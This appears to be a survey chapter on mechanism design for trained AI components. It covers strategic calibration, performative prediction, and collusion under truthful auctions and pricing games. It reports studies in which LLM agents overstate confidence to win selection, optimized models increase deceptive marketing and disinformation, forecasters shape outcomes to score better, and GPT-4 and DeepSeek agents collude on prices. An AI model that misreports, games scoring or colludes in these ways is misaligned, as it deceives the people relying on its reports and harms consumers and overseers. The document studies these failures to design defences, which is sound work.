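With w = 1 and b = 0.04, a component gains from any overstatement below 0.2 that lifts its report above the cutoff for selection. If the cutoff is 0.70, a component with a 60% chance of being correct can report just over 70%. It loses about 0.01 from its score and gains 0.04. A component with a 45% chance would have to overstate by 0.25 and lose 0.0625 for the same gain, so it does better by reporting 45%.

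Giving the score more weight narrows the range of overstatements that benefit a component. The largest is √(b/w), where b is the benefit of being selected and w is the weight, so the designer must quadruple the weight to halve it. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that for any finite weight and any positive benefit, some components will be close enough to the cutoff to gain by overstating. This is because a component receives the whole benefit once it is selected, while the loss from a small overstatement is close to zero.

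### Language models that knew their payoffs

Zhou and colleagues tested this with six language-model agents, two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each of 200 web-search queries, every agent found some material and stated its initial confidence that the material was relevant. The system would pass on material from only the two agents that reported the highest confidence. The researchers then kept the material and evidence fixed and asked each agent for its final confidence under three descriptions of its payoff.

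| Payoff described to the agent | Average change in confidence, relative to the neutral request | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral request) | 0 | 0.0% |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection and Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Agents were eligible if their initial confidence fell below the cutoff. The proper score reduced overstatement by about two thirds, but half of the eligible agents still overstated their confidence enough to cross the cutoff.

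In the experiments on these queries, selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1. No overstatement can exceed 1, so by the formula above, every overstatement that crossed the cutoff raised the expected payoff, and agents that maximized their payoffs would have crossed it whenever they could. The score therefore kept many agents from crossing it without making honesty profitable, perhaps because they estimated the payoffs badly or because models are more careful when a scoring rule is described to them.

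The measure of belief was also noisy. Even under the neutral request, agents' second reports differed from their first by 0.185 on average. The comparison with neutral reports accounts for the average drift, so the rise of 0.218 is good evidence of an effect. But any single agent's "misreport" may partly reflect an unstable belief.

### Canceling the gain from selection

If the designer knows how much being selected adds to a component's payoff, the simplest remedy is to subtract that amount when the component is selected. Only the proper score then remains, so honest reporting is strictly best again. Boutilier proposed this in 2011, and Zhou and colleagues call it compensated proper scoring.

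Their own mechanism, audited pivot scoring, adds a Groves payment. A selected component also receives the value of its contribution if it turns out to be correct, and pays the Clarke charge. The expected payoff is

expected value of its own contribution + reported value of the others' − h + w × expected proper score,

where h doesn't depend on its report. The proper score breaks the ties that a Groves payment leaves on its own, so honesty is strictly best.

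The two mechanisms differ in how much a component loses when its misreport changes the selection. Suppose there is one place, worth 1 if the answer is correct. A component has a 60% chance of being correct, and the only other component reports 70%. If the first component reports 71%, it loses about 0.012 under compensated scoring with a weight of 1. Under audited pivot scoring, it loses that amount and also pays 0.70 for a place worth 0.60 to it, so its total loss is about 0.112.

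Both mechanisms require knowing which answers were correct, including those from components that weren't selected. To save effort, the designer can check each answer with a fixed probability, such as 30%, and divide the resulting score by that probability. The average payoff stays the same, but individual payoffs vary more. With a 10% chance of checking each answer, their variance was 15 times as high as with full checking in the web-search task and 30 times as high in a task of diagnosing database faults. Training on such payoffs would require many more samples.

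### How much an imperfect maximizer can misreport

Neither a language model nor a training procedure finds the best report exactly. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a component's expected payoff is within δ of the maximum, its report differs from its belief by at most

√(δ/w)

under the Brier score. With a weight of 1, a component within 0.01 of the best payoff can misreport by up to 0.1. To keep errors below 0.05, its payoff must be within 0.0025 of the best.

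This result is useful for components without preferences because it doesn't depend on how the component arrived at its report. If training has brought the payoff close enough to the maximum, the report must be close to the truth. The second-price auction doesn't guarantee this, because an untruthful report can earn the same payoff as a truthful one.

To see whether language models could get close to the maximum, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a payoff calculator. It listed the expected payoff of every allowed report without marking the best one, and each agent then chose its report.

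| Payoff rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Queries with the same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from selection and Brier score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Under the uncompensated rule, more agents crossed the cutoff with the calculator than without it. A more capable component may therefore misreport more when the rule rewards misreporting. Under the compensated rules, the calculator almost eliminated misreporting. But the agents only had to pick the largest number from a table that included the honest report as an option. These results therefore show that the agents could follow the incentive when they could see it, but not that they would work it out for themselves.

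The extra loss under audited pivot scoring should matter most when payoff estimates are poor. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing the language models' decisions with a program that chose the report with the highest estimated payoff. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to these estimates, the program chose a report that changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. Compensated scoring would need about eight times its original weight to close the gap, which would make the variance from checking a fraction of the answers 64 times as high.

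Both rules rely on an accurate figure for the benefit of selection. Suppose that selection is worth 1.05 and the designer subtracts only 1. Under compensated scoring, the component then gains from any overstatement below about 0.22 that crosses the cutoff. Under audited pivot scoring, the limit is about 0.05 in the example with one place. When the figure was exact, the program's reports led to the same selection as honest ones for 100% of queries under both rules. With a 5% error in either direction, this fell to 46.5% under audited pivot scoring and about 15% under compensated scoring.

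The designer of a trained component usually writes the payoff formula and can calculate the benefit it contains. The training procedure may add other benefits. If developers keep the modules that the system uses most and discard the rest, heavy use helps a module survive even when the formula doesn't reward it. Neither mechanism cancels a benefit that the designer has overlooked or covers a report that changes whether the answer turns out to be correct.

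### From described payoffs to trained ones

Zhou and colleagues described payoffs to their agents but never used those payoffs to update the models' parameters. The agents may have overstated their confidence because they had learned from human text how people behave in competitions, or because they followed what looked like an instruction to maximize a number. The experiment is direct evidence about systems that give language models a description of how selection works. It is only indirect evidence about what a component would learn from being selected, and no evidence about modules that can't read a description of their payoffs. In the calibration experiments, by contrast, training did change the models' reports, but the reports didn't affect any selection.

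The slope of the payoff suggests what training would do if they did. If a component reports r and has a chance q of being correct, and f is the probability density of the cutoff, the slope is

b·f(r) − 2w(r − q).

With b = 0.04, w = 1 and cutoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope is zero at r = q + 0.02, so training would lead the component to overstate its confidence by 0.02. If every component has the same b, they all overstate by the same amount, and the system still selects the right one.

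With a fixed cutoff, whether training leads a component to overstate can depend on how much its reports vary. Suppose the cutoff is always 0.70 and q is 0.60. If the reports vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, they almost never reach the cutoff, so training leaves the average at 0.60. If the standard deviation is 0.1, some reports cross by chance and earn the benefit. Training then raises the average to about 0.68, where roughly 41% of the reports cross. The payoff formula is the same in both cases, so a component's reports may stay accurate only because they never varied enough during training to include a large enough overstatement.

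The closest experimental evidence concerns claims rather than probabilities. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were explicitly instructed to remain truthful. Competitive selection can therefore teach a model to exaggerate. But the experiment included no proper score to penalize overstatement, so it can't show how much would remain under one.

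### Penalties that change during training

A designer can penalize wrong answers and have a second component look for them, instead of scoring confidence directly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models this way. A solver either writes code for a programming problem or abstains, and an auditor either writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the code pass. Submitting code is in effect a claim that it probably works. Agarwal and colleagues say a component has an incentive for a behavior only if the training signal makes that behavior more likely, which is close to the idea of a de facto incentive.

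Their model of this game shows why a larger fixed penalty may not help. Suppose a bad answer earns the solver an extra 0.2 whether or not the auditor checks it, but brings a penalty of 1 if the auditor does. The auditor gains 1 for catching a bad answer and loses 0.1 for each check. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of answers, which leaves the solver indifferent between good and bad answers. The solver gives good answers 90% of the time, which leaves the auditor indifferent about checking. If the designer doubles the solver's penalty, the auditor needs to check only 10% of answers, but the solver's share of good answers stays at 90% because it depends only on the auditor's rewards.

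Training is not guaranteed to bring the two learners to this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues vary the rewards during training. An outer program chooses one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models on it for a while, and measures the results on separate problems. It then favors sets that have worked well recently, while still trying those whose effects are uncertain. The designer's ranking of outcomes stays fixed. From best to worst, the outcomes are a correct solution, a bug that the auditor catches, an abstention, a false alarm and a missed bug.

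On problems held out from training, the adaptive method reduced the share of all Qwen2.5-Coder-7B responses that were wrong solutions from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share ended at about 60% with fixed rewards and at 62.2% when only the solver was trained. On 400 problems from another collection, LiveCodeBench, the model gave wrong solutions to 56.75% with the adaptive method and 84% with a fixed reward based on correctness.

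Much of the reduction came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver solved fewer problems overall than the one with the fixed correctness reward, which can't have solved more than 16%. The adaptive solver must therefore have abstained or failed to finish on more than a quarter of the problems. When the designer's own ranking is converted to numerical scores, it did worse there than the original model. The balance between attempting and abstaining that it had learned on the training problems didn't suit the new ones.

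Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance. The experiment is still evidence that training a model with rewards, without giving it a description of the payoffs to reason about, can make it attempt fewer problems it would get wrong. But when Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and gave it a positive reward for abstaining, it learned to abstain almost every time.

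## Can a component be trained to change the outcome it reports on?

A forecaster can score well by predicting the outcome accurately or by influencing the outcome to match its forecast. Most work on scoring rules excludes the second possibility by assuming that the forecast doesn't affect the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes.

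Predictions often affect the outcomes they describe. In 2014, forecasters warned that there could be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015. The figure proved far too high, perhaps partly because the forecast helped trigger an international response, according to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. A trained component can make such predictions whenever people or other components act on its reports.

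### A forecast that moves its own target

Suppose a module forecasts the chance that a computing job will finish on time, and a scheduler gives more processors to jobs with higher forecasts. If the module reports q, the actual chance becomes

f(q) = 0.525 + 0.25q.

Raising the report by 10 percentage points therefore raises the chance by 2.5 points. The module's type is no longer constant, because the probability it should report depends on what it does report. The closest thing to a truthful report is a self-consistent one, which is correct once the module has made it. Here the only self-consistent report is 70%, the fixed point of f, since 0.525 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.7.

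The expected Brier score has the same form as before, with f(q) in place of a fixed belief:

−(q − f(q))² − f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first term still penalizes inaccuracy. The second used to be outside the module's control, but the module can now raise it by making the outcome more predictable.

| Report | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.5% | −0.225 |
| 70% | 70% | −0.210 |
| 80% | 72.5% | −0.205 |
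| 90% | 75% | −0.210 |
| 100% | 77.5% | −0.225 |

The best-scoring report is 80%, which overstates the actual chance by 7.5 points. A report of 90% overstates it by 15 points but scores as well as the self-consistent report of 70%. If reports had twice as much influence and 70% were still self-consistent, the best-scoring report would be 100%, and the job would have an 85% chance of finishing on time.

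### Why another proper score doesn't solve the problem

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for any strictly proper score and any self-consistent report strictly between 0 and 1, there is some way for reports to influence the outcome that makes a different report score higher.

A strictly proper score gives honest forecasters different average scores for different events, so a forecaster that can influence an event can gain by making it more predictable. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster expects −0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and −0.09 for one with a 90% chance. Near the self-consistent report, which equals the probability it produces, a small misreport loses almost no accuracy, because the loss grows with the square of the error. The gain from making the event more predictable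 grows in direct proportion to the shift, so some small misreport raises the expected score. This fails only if the report has no influence at that point, or if the average score for an honest report is at its lowest there, as it is at 50% under the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such exceptions have probability zero if f, the function from reports to probabilities, is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions.

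They also prove limits on the error. Let L be the most that the actual probability can change per unit of change in the report, which is 0.25 in the example. Under the Brier score, the best report q differs from the actual probability by at most L × |q − 0.5|. For q = 0.8 this limit is 0.075, which equals the error in the table. Errors under the logarithmic score never exceed about 0.22L, compared with 0.5L under the Brier score, and the best report in the example falls to about 77%.

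For a yes-or-no event, a designer can make the error as small as desired. Let G(q) be the average score for an honest report of q. At the best report, the error is the influence of the report multiplied by

G′(q)/G″(q),

so the designer needs a score that makes this ratio small. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential one. With G(q) = e^(25q), the ratio is 1/25, and the error in the example falls from 0.075 to 0.01. But the penalties become extremely uneven. Missing a true probability of 75% costs about 268,000 times as much as missing one of 25% by the same amount, so training would almost ignore low probabilities. They prove that any score with such a tight limit has a similar defect.

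With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only L. Having more than two outcomes means a report can also move "sideways", between forecasts that would earn the same average score if reported honestly. The proof constructs a world in which such a move makes the outcome more predictable.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds a simple class of scores that, in a model with audits, removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Chan considers only particular forms of influence.

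A forecast has even more influence when it decides which event will take place. Suppose a system has two plans, with success chances of 50% and 10%. It asks a module to forecast both, carries out the plan with the higher forecast, and applies the Brier score only to that forecast. If the module forecasts honestly, its expected score is −0.25. If it instead gives the first plan a 5% chance, the system chooses the second, whose failure is easier to predict, and the module's expected score rises to −0.09. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that proper scores can reward such misreports. As Oesterheld and colleagues recount, Yiling Chen and colleagues later proposed choosing partly at random. If every plan has some chance of selection, and the designer divides each score by that chance, the expected total counts both forecasts equally and honest forecasts again score best. However,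 the system must then sometimes carry out a plan that will probably fail.

### What the update treats as fixed

Whether training takes the scheduling module to 70% or 80% depends on how the training program calculates its updates. In ordinary supervised training, the program waits for the outcome y, treats it as data, and differentiates −(q − y)² with respect to q. The result is 2(y − q), which averages

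2(f(q) − q) = 1.5(0.7 − q).

This raises reports below 70% and lowers reports above it, so training settles at the self-consistent report. The slope of the expected score has a further term, for the report's effect on the outcome:

2(f(q) − q) + 0.25(2q − 1) = 0.8 − q.

Training that follows this slope settles at 80%. Policy-gradient training follows it without being given f, because it makes high-scoring reports more likely, whether they scored well by being accurate or by making the outcome more predictable. The score and the scheduler are the same in both cases, so the scoring rule alone doesn't determine the module's de facto incentive.

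Oesterheld and colleagues sort other methods in the same way. A network that learns the average score of each report and then picks the best one would report 80%. A search over training settings that keeps whichever settings score highest would also favor reports that influence the outcome, even if each training run treats outcomes as data. No-regret learning leads to accurate reports if the regret calculation holds the actual outcomes fixed.

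The experiments described earlier used reinforcement learning to give language models calibrated confidence. This method rewards a report for its effect on the outcome as well as for its accuracy. That did no harm in those experiments, because stating a confidence couldn't change whether a given answer was right. But if another component put more work into answers given with high confidence, the same method could teach a model to overstate its confidence.

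Much research on performative prediction has a different aim, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. By that standard, 80% is the better answer in the example. A designer who wants truthful reports should therefore check which of the two aims a published method was designed for.

Treating outcomes as data also has a problem when several reports are self-consistent. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Small updates that treat the outcome as data move the forecast to 90% if it starts above 60% and to 10% if it starts below. Both forecasts are accurate, but whether the bank fails may depend on the module's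 starting parameters. Training the module to maximize its expected Brier score can be worse, because that score is highest for a forecast of 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) cites Kabra and Patel's finding that repeated retraining can end far from the best-scoring model, or never converge, even when models affect their data in simple ways. This matters for language models whose updates change their future training data, a setting that *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) analyzes.

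Accuracy tests can also mislead. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model's performance on a sample carries over to a population when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the predictions come true only for the sample. A module could then look accurate among an app's existing users but be wrong about new ones.

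### Incentives that appear when learners compete

A report can also affect later outcomes and make a module's future task easier, as in the prediction test by Krueger and colleagues mentioned earlier. At each step, a predictor outputs two numbers, one for each of two random targets. Both targets average zero, so the most accurate forecast for each is zero. But if the second forecast is above 0.5, the first target will be exactly zero at the next step. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the predictor's expected squared error now but makes its next forecast easier.

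Their other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but an agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the training to count only the immediate reward, so they wanted the agent to defect. Cooperation would mean that training had reinforced a move because of its later effects.

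Ordinary gradient training passed both tests, but adding an outer loop called population-based training changed this. The loop regularly replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. Learners then often gave up immediate performance for later gains, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements. Each learner's own updates still did not account for later rewards, but the outer loop compared learners by their current rewards, which their earlier moves had already affected.

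This happened even when the outer loop acted after every step. Suppose one agent in a group of cooperators switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it. But the defectors' own previous moves soon lower their reward to −0.5, below the cooperators' 0, and the outer loop replaces them with copies of the cooperators.

Agents sometimes learned to cooperate without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each move, produced mostly cooperative agents in 10 of 30 runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. An agent that seldom changes its move usually gets 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so Q-learning attributes the effect of the previous move to the current one. These failures occurred only when the agent started with one bad experience of defection already in its records.

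To fix this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner. This context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training. But with only 10 learners and replacement after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping was also tested in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training with 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users sooner. Swapping had no significant effect on these changes. The researchers suggest that this was because the copies of the service had diverged, so each needed different recommendations.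 The simulation included these effects on users by design, so it shows that the choice of training method can amplify them, but it doesn't show how large they are in real services.

### A market inside the predictor

The essay series *Partial Agency* (Abram Demski, 2019) includes a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting system that is meant only to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. It might issue self-fulfilling prophecies or push the world to become more predictable. If the system works internally like a prediction market, its parts may instead have an incentive to make the world less predictable.

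Suppose an internal market pays each trader for how much it improves the forecast's Brier score. The market gives some event a 1% chance, and one trader is able to cause it. The trader moves the forecast to 99%, causes the event, and earns 0.9801 − 0.0001 = 0.98. If it had not interfered, the forecast would have needed almost no correction. The whole system scores best when the world is predictable, but a component gains most from surprises that it alone can foresee. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems* points out that rules against insider trading address the same problem among people, since a chief executive could otherwise bet against a company and then ruin it.

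The story is a thought experiment, and the incentive it describes matters only if a component can affect the world and training leads it to exploit that ability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a market's forecasts end up close to self-consistent if each trader has little weight. But their result covers only traders' influence on the event through the forecast, not their ability to cause it directly.

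*The Credit Assignment Problem*, from the same series, gives a reason to protect the part of a system that makes predictions. When a forecast is wrong, the outcome shows what it should have been, but a bad result doesn't reveal which action caused it or what reward another action would have brought. Learning systems therefore often learn to predict rewards first, then use the predictions to train their actions. If the parts that choose actions could alter those predictions, they could give themselves undeserved credit, like the parasites in the bucket brigade.

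The essay's conclusion is a reluctant one, because a strict separation would keep practical concerns, such as which predictions matter and how much computing power to give them, out of the predictive layer. In the comments, one reader replied that policy gradients can train actions without a predictive layer, though with more noise. Another proposed a compromise in which the part that acts can influence how strongly the predictor learns from each case, but not the direction of the update.

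The compromise works only if the system sets that strength before the outcome is known. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, whatever the forecast. If training counts successes twice as much as failures, the report settles at about 82%.

A protected layer that learns only by treating outcomes as data would reach the self-consistent 70% in the scheduling example. It could still settle on the 90% forecast of a bank run.

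### Does a short horizon remove the incentive?

Influencing an outcome often improves a module's score only later, so a designer might try to prevent it by training each module only on its immediate score. Krueger and colleagues' results partly support this approach, since ordinary gradient training with a short horizon passed both of their tests. The approach failed when an outer loop, or a correlation between past and present actions, allowed later effects to influence which behavior training favored.

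Developers create an outer loop of this kind whenever they deploy several versions of a module and keep the one with the best record. The stronger the influence, the faster this selection favors it. In the scheduling example, a module that reports 80% outscores a self-consistent one by only 0.005 per forecast, and the developers would need about 17,000 forecasts from each module for that gap to reach two standard errors. With twice the influence, the best report would outscore the self-consistent one by 0.06, and about 180 forecasts from each module would be enough.

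A short horizon doesn't help when a report influences the same outcome that determines its score. The scheduling example has only one round, and policy-gradient training still leads to 80%. The designer has to stop credit from passing through the outcome. That is easy when the program can differentiate the score with respect to the report, but not when a language model writes its confidence as text and learns by policy gradient.

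For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues point to decoupled approval, a method that draws the action and the request for feedback independently. With forecasts, the module would draw two independent reports for each job. The scheduler would act on one, and the training program would score the other against the outcome. Because the scored report would not affect the scheduler, it could not improve its score by changing the outcome, and training would bring the average report back to 70%.

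## Can learned components collude under a truthful mechanism?

Under dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC), no module can gain by misreporting alone, but two modules may still gain by misreporting together. Training can produce matching misreports without any agreement between modules, because it adjusts all the modules at once and each one's payoff depends on what the others have learned.

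### A joint overstatement

Suppose a system uses the VCG mechanism with the Clarke charge to choose between options A and B. Module 1 values A at 10, module 2 values B at 3, and module 3 values B at 4. Each values the other option at 0. Module 1 reports truthfully throughout.

| Reports for B by modules 2 and 3 | Winner | Charge | Payoffs of modules 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (truthful) | A | Module 1 pays 7 | 3, 0, 0 |
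| 11 and 4 | B | Module 2 pays 6 | 0, −3, 4 |
| 3 and 11 | B | Module 3 pays 7 | 0, 3, −3 |
| 11 and 11 | B | Nobody pays | 0, 3, 4 |

A module that overstates its value alone loses. Module 2, for example, pays 6 for something worth 3 to it. But if both report 11, removing either one would still leave B the winner, so neither pays anything. The system ends up with an option worth 7 instead of one worth 10.

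The joint overstatement is also a Nash equilibrium. As long as module 3 reports 11, module 2 earns 3 from any report, including the truth. Module 3 is in the same position. Module 1 could bring back A only by reporting more than 22, and it would then pay 22 for something worth 10. The slope of each module's payoff with respect to its own report is zero, so gradient training would leave the reports unchanged.

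In one respect, this collusion is more stable than ordinary price fixing. A seller in a cartel can usually profit by undercutting the others, so the cartel needs some threat to hold it together. The collusion between modules 2 and 3 holds without one, because neither module would gain by going back to truthful reports.

Learning to collude this way is harder. Module 2 gains from a win for B only if module 3 reports more than 7, and module 3 gains only if module 2 reports more than 6. If the modules train on separate payoffs and start out nearly truthful, an occasional overstatement by one of them either changes nothing or lowers that module's payoff. To collude, they would have to start with high reports or happen to raise them together.

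The same weakness appears in auctions of several items. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom describe a sale of two spectrum licenses. One bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single license. Two others each want one license and value it at $0.5 billion. If those two each bid $2 billion, they both win and pay nothing. A single bidder who wanted both licenses could get the same result by entering under two names. This matters for any system whose modules can add copies of themselves to the auction.

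The trick stops working if the large bidder values each license separately at $1 billion. Each overbidder would then pay $1 billion for a license worth half that. More generally, Ausubel and Milgrom show that the problem never arises when all bidders treat the items as substitutes. *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020) proves that in electricity markets, a condition called supermodularity ensures that losing bidders can't gain by misreporting together. But *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018) points out that the physical constraints of a power system generally violate the conditions for such guarantees. Modules are not substitutes either when they must combine their support to get an option chosen, as modules 2 and 3 must.

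### Learners that raised prices by themselves

The best-known early evidence that learners can coordinate without instructions comes from pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing sellers. Each algorithm estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the recent prices of all sellers. After each round, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

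new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round),

where α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on future profit. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried one at random. The algorithms could not communicate and knew nothing about demand beforehand.

After hundreds of thousands of rounds, prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price and far above the competitive price. If one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. Collusion weakened as sellers were added but remained substantial with three or four.

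Calvano and colleagues regard the punishment of price cuts as essential evidence of collusion, because learners can also reach high prices by mistake. They cite a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learners chose how much to produce. Output fell furthest below the competitive level when the learners had no memory and ignored the future, although such learners can't punish anyone.

A market in which sellers set their own prices isn't a truthful mechanism, so these results show only that coordination can emerge from trial and error. A different experiment is needed to test whether coordination also emerges when honest reporting is a dominant strategy.

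### Why the auction format made a difference

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, ran that experiment with two Q-learners that both valued an item at 1. The learners chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95 and kept no record of past auctions except their estimates for each bid. The researchers simulated 1,000 series of a million auctions in each format. The average price was 0.95, the highest allowed bid, in second-price auctions and only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

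Part of the explanation is that each learner updates only the estimate for the bid it made. Suppose both bid 0.20 in a first-price auction and earn 0.40 on average by winning half the time. One then tries 0.25, wins every time, and earns 0.75. The other starts losing, tries alternatives, and may settle on 0.25 as well. If it does, both earn only 0.375 on average, but their estimates for 0.20 still date from when both were bidding 0.20. Eventually 0.20 has the higher estimate again, and they may by chance return to it together.

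The payment rule determines where the bids meet again after such a disturbance. In a first-price auction, the winner does best by bidding one step above its rival, which keeps both bids low. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to lower that bid towards the loser's. The bids tend to meet at higher levels until they reach the top of their range.

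Further tests suggested that the difference arose mainly from how the truthful rule's payments affected the bidding of these particular learners, rather than from the dominant strategy. When the winner paid a mixture of its own bid and the loser's, collusion became gradually rarer as the loser's bid counted for more, even though only the pure second-price rule makes one bid dominant. Different exploration could undo this effect. When Banchio and Skrzypacz biased the learners' exploration towards low bids, bids tended to settle below the competitive level in second-price auctions too.

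The collusion in first-price auctions ended when the auctioneer revealed the lowest bid that would have won, and bids rose to about 0.90. This feedback lets a learner update its estimates for all bids after every auction. Once its rival bids 0.25, the learner's outdated estimate for 0.20 falls, because that bid would have earned nothing. Google started giving bidders this feedback in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price rules.

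Some learners bid almost truthfully in second-price auctions, but no-regret learners can leave the losing bidder bidding below its value. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute such differences between studies to the type of algorithm and to whether values persist or change between auctions. The bidders' relative values also matter. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's study, the bidders had equal values and could not bid as high as those values. A learner that kept losing had a reason to raise its bid, because it could bid 0.95, tie, and earn an average of 0.025. A bidder with a value of 0.5 has no such reason if its rival always bids more than 0.5. Banchio and Skrzypacz name unequal values as an open question, and their result is weak evidence that Q-learners with unequal values would all become truthful.

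### Agents that can pay each other

A losing bidder is indifferent among losing bids, so a very small payment can influence how it bids. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study no-regret agents whose users can tell them to make payments to one another that depend on their bids. In the paper, an auction is stable if no user gains by introducing such payments when nobody else uses them.

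The second-price auction is unstable when users can pay each other's agents to change their bids. Suppose two agents bid for users with values of 1 and 0.5. If the first agent always bids 1, the second earns nothing from any losing bid. If the first user also promises it 0.01 whenever it bids zero, zero becomes its only best bid, and any no-regret learner will learn to bid it. The first user then gets the item for free and keeps 0.99 after the promised payment, compared with 0.5 if both bids were truthful. The auctioneer's revenue falls to zero apart from what it earns while the agents are still learning.

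To prove that this can be an equilibrium, Kolumbus and colleagues add a second promise, that the first agent will pay the others a very large sum if it bids anything except its true value. This makes truthful bidding strictly dominant for the first agent and makes it too expensive for a rival to bribe that agent into bidding less. The winner therefore bids truthfully, and only losing bidders misreport. The result holds for any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ.

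In a first-price auction, the losing agent needs a larger payment, because it could otherwise profit by outbidding a low bid. With the same values, the first user does best by offering 0.25 for each bid of zero, if the second user makes no payments. By Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas, the users then earn about 0.56 and 0.25, instead of 0.5 and nothing. The auctioneer's revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.10.

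Strict incentive compatibility offers little protection against side payments. In the staircase auction described earlier, a bidder with value 0.5 loses 0.0625 on average by bidding zero. If the designer uses that auction in only 1% of rounds to keep learners truthful, the average loss falls to 0.000625 per round, and any larger payment per round outweighs it.

A designer who calculates every module's score can prevent these deals by banning transfers. This is harder when modules hold wealth or tokens they can spend, or when they belong to different owners. In a chain of auctions where each winner pays the previous winner, a price of zero would also leave the earlier module without credit for its work.

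### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without a long period of trial and error first. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The competitive price in this market was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.92.

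The agents quickly raised their prices above the competitive level, and the wording of the prompt affected how far they went. When the prompt included a note that lower prices usually sell more, the average price was about 1.69. When the prompt instead repeated the importance of profit, prices were higher and the agents earned almost the full monopoly profit. The researchers repeated the second condition in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and the average price was 1.79.

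The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues restarted completed runs from earlier points, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence expressing that wish. The agents then set higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

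Wording also mattered in first-price auctions. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

Two more recent experiments tested whether differences between the sellers prevent collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They told "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long horizon and "myopic" ones to focus on the present.

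| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
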